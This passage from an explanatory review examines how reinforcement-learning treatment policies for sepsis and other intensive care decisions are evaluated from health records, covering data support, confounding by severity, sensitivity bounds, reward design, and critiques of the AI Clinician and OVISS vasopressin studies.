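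They also showed that the program advised no treatment for one patient between hours 20 and 35, although the patient's blood pressure was below the recommended 65 mmHg for much of that time. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a single cherry-picked case from a different model. They added that the patient's own doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 mmHg for more than 10 hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, probably for reasons missing from the record. One case can't show how often a program gives such advice, but it does show that a policy can score well and still give advice that intensive care doctors would question, so it is worth reading the recommendations as well as the score.

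Komorowski and colleagues pointed out that the choice of patients also left out the decision of whether to start a drug at all, which is one of the hardest parts of treating sepsis.

In their reply, they mainly argued that the AI policy is nothing like a zero-drug policy because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give, whereas a policy that benefited from the bias towards healthy patients would mostly recommend no drugs. But the criticism from Jeter's group was broader. A sick patient drops out of the calculation whenever the policy and the doctor disagree, including when the policy recommends more drug than the doctor gave. An average over all patients also doesn't show how the program would treat the sickest. According to the reply, the program would put more patients on a low dose of vasopressor, but it could do that while undertreating people in severe shock. A breakdown of its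 recommendations by severity would have been more relevant.

The other defense was that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended dose combination. In the other 237, nearly a third, 5% or fewer had. Even 5% is only slightly above chance, since a doctor choosing at random among the 25 combinations would pick each one 4% of the time. An average state in the training data has about 260 four-hour periods, so 5% is about 13 of them. If those 13 came from different patients, their death rate would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points at the 22.5% mortality the team reported.

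How useful 5% support is also depends on the method. A program that plans with transition counts needs data only for each step. It can join the first day of one patient's stay to the second day of another's, if the state includes everything relevant about both patients. Importance sampling needs whole stays that match the policy's choices, and at 5% per step, a 13-step match occurs in about one stay in 80 quadrillion. The probability isn't zero, so this meets the formal definition of support, but no hospital database will contain such a stay.

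The distinction also reconciles the reply's claim that the program avoids rare decisions with its argument that AI may find treatment patterns that are "new or infrequent". Both can be true if the program combines familiar steps into an unfamiliar sequence. The evidence for such a sequence then comes from the simulator, so the strength of that evidence depends heavily on whether the simulator is right.

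### The simulated death rate

Jeter's group had asked for evidence that the transition counts fit the data. Komorowski and colleagues responded by simulating 2.5 million patients, using the learned transitions and choosing doses as the doctors had. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% among real patients, and the average stay was 14.51 periods, compared with 14.42.

The match looks impressive, but it is almost guaranteed if the doctors' policy and the transitions both come from counts in the same records. Let N(s) be the number of periods in state s, N(s, a) the number of those in which doctors gave dose a, and N(s, a, s′) the number of those followed by state s′. The simulation picks a dose and then a next state, so its overall chance of moving from s to s′ is

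Σₐ [N(s, a)/N(s)] × [N(s, a, s′)/N(s, a)] = N(s, s′)/N(s)

where N(s, s′) counts all moves from s to s′, whatever the dose. The dose has disappeared. Someone could shuffle the dose labels at random within each state, which would destroy all information about what the drugs do, and the simulated mortality would be the same.

A simulation built in this way from complete stays, with starting states drawn from the same patients, must reproduce their death rate and average length of stay, apart from differences caused by sampling noise and the removal of rare transitions. A match therefore shows that the team counted correctly and that removing rare transitions barely changed these figures. It can't show whether the simulation is accurate for any particular dose, especially a rare one.

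In Choudhary and colleagues' simulator with the threshold of 5, the doctors' policy gave 77% survival, the same as in the records, but the best policy reached an implausible 96%. In the version with the threshold of 20, choosing doses at random gave 78% survival, the same as the doctors' policy. The researchers attribute this to the records containing few poor decisions, and to their rule that a disallowed dose counts as a random choice among the allowed ones. A harder test of a simulator would be to predict outcomes for held-out patients whose doctors gave unusual doses.

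### Keeping policies within the records

One remedy is to forbid actions that doctors seldom take. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* uses an algorithm that ignores any action whose estimated probability under the doctors' policy is below a threshold. The study scores a survival as 100 and a death as 0, so the doctors' score of 94.09 is their patients' survival rate. Candidate policies scored close to 100 when the effective sample size was small, and their scores fell as the sample size rose. Of the policies that met the study's minimum effective sample size, the one using standard 4-hour periods scored 94.92 on test patients, with an interval from 92.53 to 96.73, so most of the apparent advantage over doctors had disappeared. However, a strict threshold can exclude a good treatment that only a few doctors use.

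Conservative Q-learning is a softer approach that lowers the estimated value of actions poorly represented in the data. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it can still overrate weakly supported actions, and tests a version with an extra penalty for them. Such methods count a lack of evidence against a treatment, which is sensible in intensive care but also penalizes good new treatments. They change only what the program learns, so the resulting policy still needs evaluating. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that researchers using these methods still need to ask why doctors chose the treatments they did.

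Researchers can also use the learned policy only where doctors' choices vary. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2018) tried several ways of combining the policy with doctors' decisions, and the best-scoring one followed the doctors for mild and severe patients and the policy for those in between. The middle group is therefore a reasonable place to look for improvements, but we can't tell from the score whether the policy is worse than doctors for severe patients or just impossible to evaluate there.

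Nanayakkara and colleagues cut the number of dose combinations from 25 to 9, so that each has more records. They also rank treatments by combining estimated value with how likely doctors are to choose them, and they penalize uncertainty. But pooling adds records to each action partly by redefining which doses count as the same. All vasopressor doses above 0.15 micrograms per kilogram per minute become one action, so the pooled records can't show whether some of those doses are too high.

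Recommending several acceptable options instead of one can greatly increase the overlap with doctors' recorded decisions. Suppose the doctors' three favorite doses in each state account for 40%, 25% and 15% of their decisions. A policy that always gives the favorite would match all 13 decisions in a 13-step stay about seven times in a million. If it chooses among all three in the doctors' own proportions, 5.5% of stays match, or about 212 of the 3,855 test patients in Gottesman's experiment, and each matching stay gets equal weight. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* uses the number of options to control how far a policy departs from practice.

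However, such a policy can only drop doctors' less common choices. The score also depends on doctors choosing among the options in the stated proportions. Gottesman and colleagues saw it as an advantage that doctors would use their own judgment here, but if they do, patients are no longer treated under the policy the researchers scored.

The last option is to leave unsupported cases unscored. In the invented example, this means excluding the 300 severe patients and comparing the policies on the mild ones. Mortality is then 5% under both, and the supposed benefit of giving no drugs disappears. *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins* (2026) develops this idea for sequences of treatment, counting a patient as supported only if the planned treatment has at least a minimum probability at every later decision, and using a mechanistic model for everyone else. Lowering the minimum keeps more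 patients and reduces reliance on the model, but allows very large weights.

Researchers who don't trust such a model can report a range, like the 3.5% to 33.5% in the example. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) describes methods that narrow the range by assuming that outcomes change smoothly. In sepsis, the patients with no comparable untreated cases in the records are often the sickest, since doctors almost never leave such patients untreated. A score that excludes them may be accurate, but it doesn't apply to the patients most likely to die.

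## Can records separate a treatment's effect from how sick the patient was?

Doctors usually have a reason for giving a drug to some patients and not others. If that reason also affects survival, comparing the two groups mixes the drug's effect with the effect of the reason. Statisticians call such a reason a confounder. In intensive care the most important one is severity, because sicker patients get more drugs and die more often.

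### When a helpful drug looks harmful

Suppose a database holds records for 1,000 patients, half mildly ill and half severely ill. Doctors gave a drug to 20% of the mildly ill patients and 80% of the severely ill ones.

| Patients | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 4 (4%) | 400 | 24 (6%) |
| Severe | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| All | 500 | 124 (24.8%) | 500 | 64 (12.8%) |

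The drug lowers mortality in both groups, yet treated patients overall die almost twice as often because most of them were severely ill to begin with.

Importance weights correct this if the state includes severity. In the estimate for treating everyone, each treated mild patient counts 5 times (1/0.2) and each treated severe patient 1.25 times (1/0.8). That gives 4 × 5 + 120 × 1.25 = 170 deaths per 1,000, or 17%. The same calculation for treating nobody gives 23%. Without severity in the state, every patient gets a weight of 2, and the estimates become 24.8% for treating everyone and 12.8% for treating nobody. A program trained on those records would learn to withhold a drug that saves 60 lives per 1,000, and a larger database would make the estimates more precise without correcting the error.

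### An assumption that data cannot check

Every estimator described so far assumes that the records contain all the confounders. The formal version, sequential ignorability, applies to each decision in turn. Among patients with the same recorded history, the doctor's choice must tell us nothing more about how they would fare under any treatment. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, write that observational data almost always violate this when the behavior policy is unknown. Doctors also go by how patients look and what they say, which rarely ends up in a database. (A language model picks its response from its input alone, so a log of the full input meets the condition for the response, though not for a user's choice of model.)

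No statistic computed from the records can confirm the assumption. Without severity, the invented database shows 500 treated patients with 124 deaths and 500 untreated patients with 64. A harmful drug that doctors gave by tossing a coin could produce exactly the same records, so any statistic would be the same in both cases. Adding more variables helps only if they include the missing one. A later study of the drug vasopressin used falsification tests, which can reveal some hidden confounders but can't show that none remain. Gottesman and colleagues therefore want clinicians to judge whether the records contain everything that guides their decisions.

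Repeated decisions make it harder to separate a treatment's effect from how sick the patient was. For example, a patient's blood pressure influences the next dose, which then influences their blood pressure at the following decision. Adjusting only for the patient's condition at the start can then bias the estimated effect (*Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings*, 2026). The records therefore have to be complete enough to adjust for the patient's condition at every decision.

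### Reasons that nobody recorded

Sometimes doctors and families agree to stop prolonging a patient's life and switch to comfort care. The doctors reduce the vasopressors and the patient dies. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) argues that a program may mistake reducing vasopressors for the right response to worsening illness, because the records don't label decisions to switch to comfort care.

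Ren and Liao trained two programs on MIMIC-III. One was trained to imitate the doctors and received each patient's earlier doses as input. The other didn't receive those doses and was trained partly on estimated rewards. Ren and Liao then changed only the lactate values of test patients. Lactate is a blood marker that guidelines use to decide when to intensify treatment. As lactate rose, the imitator's recommended doses fell by up to about 15%, while the other program's rose by about 10%. Yet the imitator did better on the usual measures. Its doses were much closer to the doctors', and fitted Q evaluation estimated its value at 65.3, compared with 63.4 for the other program.

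This shows that a policy can score higher while responding in the wrong direction. Whether comfort care was the cause is less clear, since nobody knew which patients had received it. The imitation component of the second program's training also penalized errors on non-zero doses 21 times as heavily as errors on zero doses, which may itself have discouraged low doses. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) raises the same concern about comfort care, and adds that a policy may need adjusting for differences between the patients in the records and those it will treat.

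The AI Clinician team tried to deal with comfort care by excluding some patients who died. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt the system from the team's code, which excludes patients who had received vasopressors, were off them at the end of the data window, and died within 24 hours. The aim is sensible, but the rule depends on the outcome. If two patients come off vasopressors and one dies the next day, only the survivor stays in the data, so stopping the drug looks safer than it was.

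Missing diagnoses can have a similar effect. Namkoong's group gives the example of undiagnosed heart failure, which can delay the recognition of sepsis, and therefore the first antibiotics, in patients already at higher risk.

### Differences lost in compression

Information about even a recorded confounder can be lost when researchers reduce each patient's 48 variables to one of 750 states. The program treats patients in the same state as interchangeable, so any remaining difference in severity between them acts like the missing column in the invented database.

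Gottesman and colleagues got largely different treatment advice when they re-ran their clustering, so the advice depended on which patients shared a cluster. This doesn't prove that the clusters hid differences in severity, because several doses may have had nearly equal estimated values.

Ji and colleagues found a clear example by reading the clinical notes of patients for whom the program recommended unusually aggressive treatment. One woman was recovering well from heart bypass surgery, and her doctors were using diuretics to remove fluid. Her state occurred 632 times in the training data, and the doctors' most common choice was 30 mL of fluid and no vasopressor. The program recommended 848 mL and a moderate dose of vasopressor, which doctors had chosen 6 times. In two of five simulated courses, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors. Doctors would normally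 wean a patient off the drug and watch her for a while before letting her leave.

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues tested how much such design choices matter. They trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward of each action, on data from 7,956 sepsis patients, and changed one choice at a time. The table shows how often each version recommended a vasopressor.

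| Version | Periods with a vasopressor |
|---|---|
| Doctors, 1-hour periods | 16% |
| Baseline program, 1-hour periods | 60% |
| Same program, different random seeds | 52% to 73% |
| Different network for summarizing patient history | 77% |
| Past treatment left out of the state | 100% |
| Doctors, 4-hour periods | 26% |
| Baseline program, 4-hour periods | 71% |

Lu and colleagues offer an explanation for the effect of leaving out past treatment. Patients who have already had a lot of fluid are less likely to be given more, and they are also more likely to do badly. If the program's data omit the earlier doses, this confounding makes giving more fluid look better than it is. In the invented database, confounding made treatment look harmful, so we can't assume the bias always runs in the same direction. Three earlier deep learning systems for sepsis had left out past treatment.

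They have no such explanation for the random seeds or the choice of network. Policies from different seeds had similar estimated values, so those estimates gave no grounds for choosing among them. The policies were also five to seven times as likely as doctors to give vasopressors to patients with mild organ failure, and rarely gave the sickest patients the maximum doses that doctors commonly used. Confounding by severity would lead the policies to undertreat the sickest patients, but the overtreatment of mild cases probably has another cause, such as extrapolation to doses that doctors seldom gave those patients.

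### Low blood pressure that vanishes from the record

Jeter and colleagues pointed out that averaging readings over 4 hours can hide the reason for a treatment. Suppose a patient's hourly blood pressure readings are 75, 50, 72 and 75 mmHg, and the doctor starts a vasopressor at the second reading. The average is 68, above the recommended minimum of 65. The patient therefore appears to have had normal pressure when given the vasopressor, and the program may learn that this is good practice. The average also includes the recovery that the drug produced, even though the program treats it as the patient's state before the drug.

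In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues accepted that 4 hours is "quite coarse" and called it a trade-off between the available data and the ability to model sudden changes.

Lu's group kept events in order by ending each period at the moment of treatment and moving later measurements into the next period, a practice they noted is rare in reinforcement learning. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* pairs the measurements from one period with the treatment in the following period. This keeps the drug's effect out of the state, but when periods are long, doctors may be responding to something that happened after the state was recorded.

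The same study compared periods of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on 18,377 stays, after finding that nearly all earlier work had copied the AI Clinician's 4 hours. Policies trained with 1- and 2-hour periods gave the most consistent results overall. On 4-hour test data, though, the main set of policies scored within 0.6 points of each other whichever period they were trained with. Shortening the periods to reduce confounding also reduces precision, because more decisions mean fewer matching patients. During model selection, the effective sample size was at most 80 with hourly data but reached more than 350 with 8-hour data.

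### The U-shaped plot

For a simpler comparison, the AI Clinician paper plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses. The curve is roughly U-shaped, which seems to show that following the program saves lives.

Gottesman and colleagues drew this plot for their own learned policy, one that chooses doses at random and one that never treats anyone. All three plots had the same shape, and the vasopressor curves were indistinguishable.

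The never-treat policy always recommends a dose of zero, so the distance from its recommendation is just the dose the patient received. In the plot, patients who got more of the drug died more often, which we would expect if doctors give more to sicker patients. In the invented database, the 500 patients who got no drug had a mortality of 12.8%, and the other 500 had 24.8%, even though the drug helped.

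Other policies give similar curves because the four non-zero dose categories are quartiles, and most of the doses that doctors gave were small. Suppose typical doses in the four categories are 0.02, 0.06, 0.15 and 0.7 units. A patient who received 0.9 is far above the recommendation whether it was zero, 0.02 or 0.15. Only a recommendation from the top category makes the gap much smaller, so policies that disagree about all the smaller doses still give almost the same curve. If a program reserves its top category for the sickest patients, those who received less than it recommended will also have high mortality, whatever the drug does.

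Komorowski and colleagues themselves described a further weakness in the AI Clinician's version. It used each patient's average gap, so someone who received a liter more than recommended and later a liter less counted as a perfect match. Their reply included a new plot of the total absolute gap, which keeps these differences from cancelling out. But the total tends to grow with length of stay and amount of treatment, both of which are related to severity.

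The plots also differed between databases. Jeter and colleagues noticed that receiving 1.2 L less fluid than recommended was associated with nearly double the mortality in MIMIC-III but with no difference in eRI. The AI Clinician team replied that the MIMIC-III test set was much smaller, and that doctors don't yet know whether restricting fluid is harmful. Both points are reasonable, but they make the plots weak evidence for the program's fluid doses.

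### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Researchers who can't rule out hidden confounders can ask how strong one would have to be to overturn their conclusion. Namkoong and colleagues adapted a method that the statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed for single decisions. Let h be a patient's recorded history, let u and u′ be two values of a hidden factor, and let β be the doctors' policy. The method assumes that, for any two actions a and a′,

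[β(a|h,u) / β(a′|h,u)] ÷ [β(a|h,u′) / β(a′|h,u′)] ≤ Γ

The hidden factor can change the odds of choosing one action over another by at most a factor of Γ. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the invented database, the odds of treatment are 4 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 4 for mild ones, so severity corresponds to a Γ of 16.

Now suppose severity is missing from that database. Of the 500 treated patients, 124 died, but we don't know how many of the 500 untreated patients would have died if given the drug. Without hidden confounding, that number would also be 124, but hidden confounding could make their odds of death up to Γ times higher or lower than those of the treated patients. At Γ = 2, the lower limit is about 71 deaths among the untreated patients, for a total of 195 deaths among all 1,000 patients, or 19.5%. The other limits are calculated the same way.

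| Γ | Mortality if everyone is treated | Mortality if nobody is treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.8% | 12.8% |
| 2 | 19.5% to 32.3% | 9.8% to 17.7% |
| 4 | 16.2% to 40.8% | 8.2% to 24.9% |
| 16 | 13.4% to 54.4% | 6.9% to 41.5% |
| True values | 17.0% | 23.0% |

At Γ = 2 the drug still looks harmful. The two ranges meet at about 2.25, and above that threshold, called the design sensitivity, the data no longer show which policy is better. Nobody can determine the true Γ from the data, so someone who knows the hospital has to judge whether an unrecorded factor could plausibly change the odds of treatment that much.

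Namkoong's group tested their method on a sepsis simulator, where they knew each policy's true value. Each simulated patient's treatment involved up to five decisions, and the policies differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. The researchers let a hidden factor influence that first decision, with a true Γ of 5. With their method, they could show that giving antibiotics was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. With a cruder method, which multiplies the weight of each bad outcome by Γ and divides the weight of each good one by Γ, they could show this only up to 1.75.

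The result is encouraging for cases where only one decision is confounded, and the researchers argue that starting antibiotics may be one. It offers little evidence about the AI Clinician, whose patients had about 14 dosing decisions each, any of which might depend on something unrecorded. The simulated doctors also took the best action 85% of the time after the first step, so many patients' treatment matched the policies being tested.

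### Why many confounded decisions are worse than one

Namkoong and colleagues show the problem with a toy example in which treatment has no effect. Half the patients will survive regardless, and doctors have some sign of which ones, but it isn't in the records. With Γ = 2, doctors treat these patients 59% of the time and the others 41% of the time, at every decision.

After one decision, 59% of treated patients survive, although the true survival rate is 50% under any policy. After 13 decisions, patients treated every time are 2^6.5, or about 90, times as likely to be destined survivors as not, so 99% of them survive, compared with 1% of those never treated. Even with Γ = 1.2, where doctors treat destined survivors 52% of the time and other patients 48% of the time, always treating would appear to give 77% survival. These figures already assume an infinitely large database, so more data would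 not correct the error.

The 2019 method doesn't extend to several confounded decisions, because finding the worst case becomes a much harder optimization problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some progress since then. Some methods subtract a worst-case penalty at each step, and one gives the tightest possible bounds when the hidden factor is "memoryless", which roughly means that it doesn't carry over from one step to the next. That assumption doesn't suit an undiagnosed chronic disease or a decision to switch to comfort care, because both persist.

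*Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects, with application to a study of victimization* (2026) derives the tightest possible bounds for treatments that change over time, but reports that practical estimators for them are hard to build. A thesis, *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), proposes bounds that hold no matter how strong the hidden factor is. It also notes that older bounds with equally few assumptions can be very wide.

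*Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) hides diabetes in the same sepsis simulator and uses the strongest influence among the recorded vital signs as a guide for limiting how strong the hidden factor might be. This is better than picking a limit arbitrarily, but it could mislead if the hidden factor matters more than any recorded vital sign.

### Should the reward be survival or blood pressure?

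Jeter and colleagues objected to rewarding the AI Clinician only for survival, because fluids and vasopressors correct low blood pressure in the short term but don't cure the infection. They argued that a program whose rewards ignore blood pressure can't learn the link between pressure and dose, and may recommend vasopressors for patients whose pressure is normal.

Short-term rewards also have a statistical advantage, since a dose is easier to connect with what happens in the next hour than with survival months later. In experiments by Lu's group, policies trained on long-term outcomes varied much more between random seeds than those trained on hourly changes in predicted mortality.

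Komorowski and colleagues answered that better short-term numbers don't reliably mean better survival. They cited trials in which different blood pressure targets made no difference to mortality, and other trials as evidence that improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can ultimately reduce survival. Finding no difference between blood pressure targets is a weaker result than finding harm, but it is still a good reason not to judge a policy by blood pressure alone.

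The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate training from evaluation. A program can learn from blood pressure during treatment, as long as we still judge it by survival. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026) offers some support for keeping survival in the reward too. Using data from 47,144 intensive care stays, it compares programs trained only to reduce pain with programs trained to reduce both pain and deaths within 30 days of discharge. It concludes that counting later deaths could be critical for safety even if pain relief remains the main goal.

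Neither kind of reward removes confounding. Doctors start vasopressors because blood pressure is falling, so the records link the drug to low pressure as well as to death. In the stroke study, where the reward was based mainly on patients' disability after three months, Rhee found that severity could still distort a learned policy's apparent benefit. The policy seemed to beat the doctors by 0.0101, a highly significant difference. Rhee then took each patient's reward and subtracted the reward a model had predicted from the patient's condition on arrival. The advantage fell to 0.0025, no longer distinguishable from zero.

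This subtraction should not change the true difference between any two fixed policies, because both start with the same patients and so lose the same amount. The drop therefore suggests that the original estimate partly measured how sick patients were on arrival. But Rhee also retrained the policy for the new reward and removed separate terms for death and good recovery, which may explain some of the drop.

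## Have newer clinical studies answered the criticisms?

The most prominent study since the AI Clinician addresses a much narrower question. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) looked for the best time to add vasopressin as a second vasopressor for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first one. Its result rests on many more matching patients than the earlier sepsis scores did, but hidden confounding could still explain it.

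### A single yes-or-no decision

The team learned a rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. For each hour, up to 120 hours after the onset of shock, the rule recommended either starting vasopressin or waiting. It didn't cover the dose or when to stop. The team tested the rule on another 628 patients from the same hospitals, then on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals.

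In those external data, the rule would have given vasopressin to far more patients than the doctors did, and to less severely ill ones.

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time since onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median lactate at that point (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |
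| Median organ failure score at that point (0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |

Two results favored the rule. Weighted importance sampling estimated its value at 31 points above the doctors', with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. In a separate regression that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 0.81 times as high when care matched the rule as when it didn't (0.73 to 0.91). The overall death rate in the external data was 41%. If that was also the rate when care differed from the rule, about 36% died when care matched it. A difference of that size is easier to believe than the AI Clinician's score, which implied that changing doses could at least halve mortality.

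The odds ratio compares patients whose doctors happened to agree with the rule with patients whose doctors didn't. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, nevertheless describes it as the projected reduction in mortality if the model had guided treatment. The CHEST Physician headline *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* also presents the association as cause and effect, although Natalie Achamallah, the critical care physician quoted in the article, says OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

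### How many patients' care matched the rule?

Once a patient is on vasopressin, the rule makes no further recommendations. A patient's care therefore matches the rule throughout if the doctors started the drug in the recommended hour, or if the rule never recommended it and the doctors never gave it.

The published counts allow a rough estimate of how many patients were treated as the rule recommended throughout. In the external data, doctors started vasopressin in 3,186 patients and the rule recommended it for 8,884. Both happened in 2,362 patients, assuming that this figure also refers to the external data, and in 338 of them (14%) the doctors started it in the same hour the rule recommended. By subtraction, neither the rule nor the doctors chose vasopressin for another 509 patients. Treatment therefore matched the rule throughout for about 847 patients, or 8%. This is a big improvement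 on the 25 matches that Gottesman's group found among 3,855 patients, mostly because there is one decision to match instead of a long series of doses.

The evidence about starting the drug comes from the 338 patients, though, not the 509. Those 338 have to represent 8,884 patients, so each one counts about 26 times on average. If the weights were equal within each of the two groups, the effective sample size would be about 440. Real weights vary, so the true figure is probably lower.

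The internal test had fewer patients, which made its estimate less precise. If the same proportions held, about 21 of the 628 patients started vasopressin in the recommended hour. The estimated advantage was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129.

It is harder to judge support, meaning whether the records include enough patients who were treated as the OVISS rule recommends. The rule differs greatly from what doctors did, since 73% of the patients for whom it recommended vasopressin never received any. However, nearly half of the patients from the Boston hospital in the external data received the drug, so the records contain at least some evidence about frequent use.

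In *OVISS*, an appraisal for intensive care doctors on The Bottom Line, Hrishee Vaidya objects that the learning algorithm could choose, without penalty, an action that no doctor had taken in a given state. This is less of a danger with two possible actions than with the AI Clinician's 25, but it could still matter for mildly ill patients, who seldom get a second vasopressor. Every importance weight also depends on the team's model of the doctors' choices, and Vaidya points out that the paper doesn't report how accurately that model predicts them.

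### The 31 points

According to The Bottom Line, the program lost 20 points if a patient died and gained 1 point for every hour the patient survived. It earned further points when lactate, blood pressure, organ failure or the norepinephrine dose improved over the next few hours. Vaidya notes the odd consequence that a patient who leaves for an ordinary ward after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies in intensive care after 44 hours, because 44 − 20 = 24.

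Because 41% of patients died, the penalty for death lowers the average score by about 8 points per patient. If the main result, the published difference of 31, is in these units, even a rule that saved everyone could gain only about 8 points by avoiding the penalty. The other 23 would have to come from better measurements or more hours of recorded survival. But the team ended each record once a patient had been off norepinephrine for 12 hours, so a patient who recovers quickly collects fewer hourly points than one who stays in shock for days. Part of the advantage could therefore come from patients with long illnesses.

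The paper also reports a difference of 29 for mortality alone. The penalty for deaths can't produce that number by itself on this scale, so either the number includes the hourly points or the team rescaled the results. Either way, we can't translate the 31 points into lives saved.

The findings also depended on the team's modeling choices. When the team gave every component of the reward the same weight, or used 2-hour steps, the results were no longer statistically significant. When they discounted future rewards by 5% an hour instead of 1%, the odds ratio for death rose from 0.81 to 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11.

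### Could comfort care explain the lower mortality?

Kalimouttou's team took confounding more seriously than most earlier studies and ran three kinds of check. One was the E-value, the minimum strength that a hidden confounder would need to explain a result away. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a common outcome like death in septic shock, statisticians approximate the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio, which here is √0.81 = 0.9, or 1.11 when inverted. E is then 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46, the value in the paper. A hidden factor could explain the whole result if, after the analysis's adjustments, it were still linked to both matching care and survival by a risk ratio of 1.46 each. By the same formula, ratios of 1.27 would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

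Those ratios are not large, and bias from comfort care could easily produce larger ones. Ren and Liao cite research in which withdrawal of life support preceded between 0% and 84% of intensive care deaths. Doctors wouldn't normally add a new vasopressor for a patient whose family has agreed to stop treatment. The rule has no information about that agreement and recommends vasopressin for almost everyone. These patients are therefore counted among those whose care differed from the rule, and nearly all of them die.

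Suppose vasopressin has no effect, all patients on comfort care die, and 36% of other patients die whether or not their care matches the rule. If patients on comfort care make up 8% of the group whose care differed from the rule and none of the group whose care matched it, then 41% of the first group and 36% of the second die, a difference equal to the whole apparent benefit. The published analysis is more complicated because it compares care hour by hour, but the example shows how few patients on comfort care would be needed to produce that difference.

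In another check, the team added features of the hospital and the intensive care unit to the regression. The odds ratio for the Pittsburgh hospitals, which supplied 6,251 of the external patients, was then 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01. The team calls this consistent with the main result. The direction is the same, but the interval now includes 1, which would mean no effect.

The team also ran two falsification tests, which look for links that should not exist. In one, they checked whether matching the rule was linked to dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered time block. They found no significant link, but this test could hardly detect comfort care, which makes death more likely in both kinds of block.

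The other test replaced the learned rule with an arbitrary one that starts vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock. Matching this rule had no significant link with mortality (odds ratio 1.10, from 0.94 to 1.30). This is more reassuring, because any bias from comfort care should have made matching the arbitrary rule look beneficial too. But the test assumes that giving everyone vasopressin at two hours does nothing for survival, which is strange when the study's learned rule gives the drug to 87% of patients at a median of four hours. If starting early saves lives, the arbitrary rule should have shown some benefit.

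### A gain that disappeared in stroke patients

Rhee's study of stroke drugs tested whether an apparently positive result would hold up. The learned policy's advantage fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025 once Rhee subtracted each patient's predicted outcome from the reward. Even the larger figure was clinically small. One point on the 0-to-6 disability scale equals 0.167 in these units, so 0.0101 is about 6% of a point.

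Before the correction, the result had an E-value of 18.37. Rhee concludes that a high E-value cannot protect against confounding carried by the reward. That warning is reasonable, but the number is misleading because of how Rhee converted the advantage to a risk ratio. Dividing the advantage by its standard error and taking the exponential turns 0.06 points into a risk ratio of about 9. With this method, even a tiny effect gets a high E-value if it is estimated precisely enough, so 18.37 can't be compared with the 1.46 in OVISS.

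Other parts of the study support the negative conclusion better. When the outcome was disability after one year, the correction reduced the advantage from 0.0133 to −0.0004. A conventional analysis without reinforcement learning found no significant reduction in repeat strokes for any of the treatments compared. Rhee also gives a plausible reason the program had so little to improve. In these Korean specialist hospitals, more than 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, already received the anticoagulants that guidelines recommend.

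Rhee turned this experience into a six-step checklist for studies of learned treatment policies. OVISS does fairly well on some steps.

| Rhee's check | OVISS |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation of the policy | Weighted importance sampling instead |
| Effective sample size of at least 10% | About 4% at best, by the estimate above |
| E-value for hidden confounders | 1.46 |
| Reward corrected for the patient's initial prognosis | Not in the main article |
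| Agreement with other causal methods | Weighted regression, odds ratio 0.81 |
| Stable results across subgroups | No significant differences by sex, race or age |

The checklist comes from a single registry, and Rhee says it still needs testing on others. Its first step also depends on how researchers prepare the data, because fitted Q evaluation can be badly wrong when they group events into fixed time intervals.

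### Measurements and treatments out of step

Fixed intervals are almost universal in this field. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies of treatment policies learned from health records and found that 43 had converted the records to regular intervals. (Vaidya also wrote the OVISS appraisal.)

As the earlier blood pressure example showed, averaging over an interval can mix a drug's effects into the state that is supposed to precede it. *Off by a Beat* (Tang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies this misaligned timing in sepsis research. The recommended remedy, as Frost and colleagues describe it, is to pair each treatment with measurements from the interval before.

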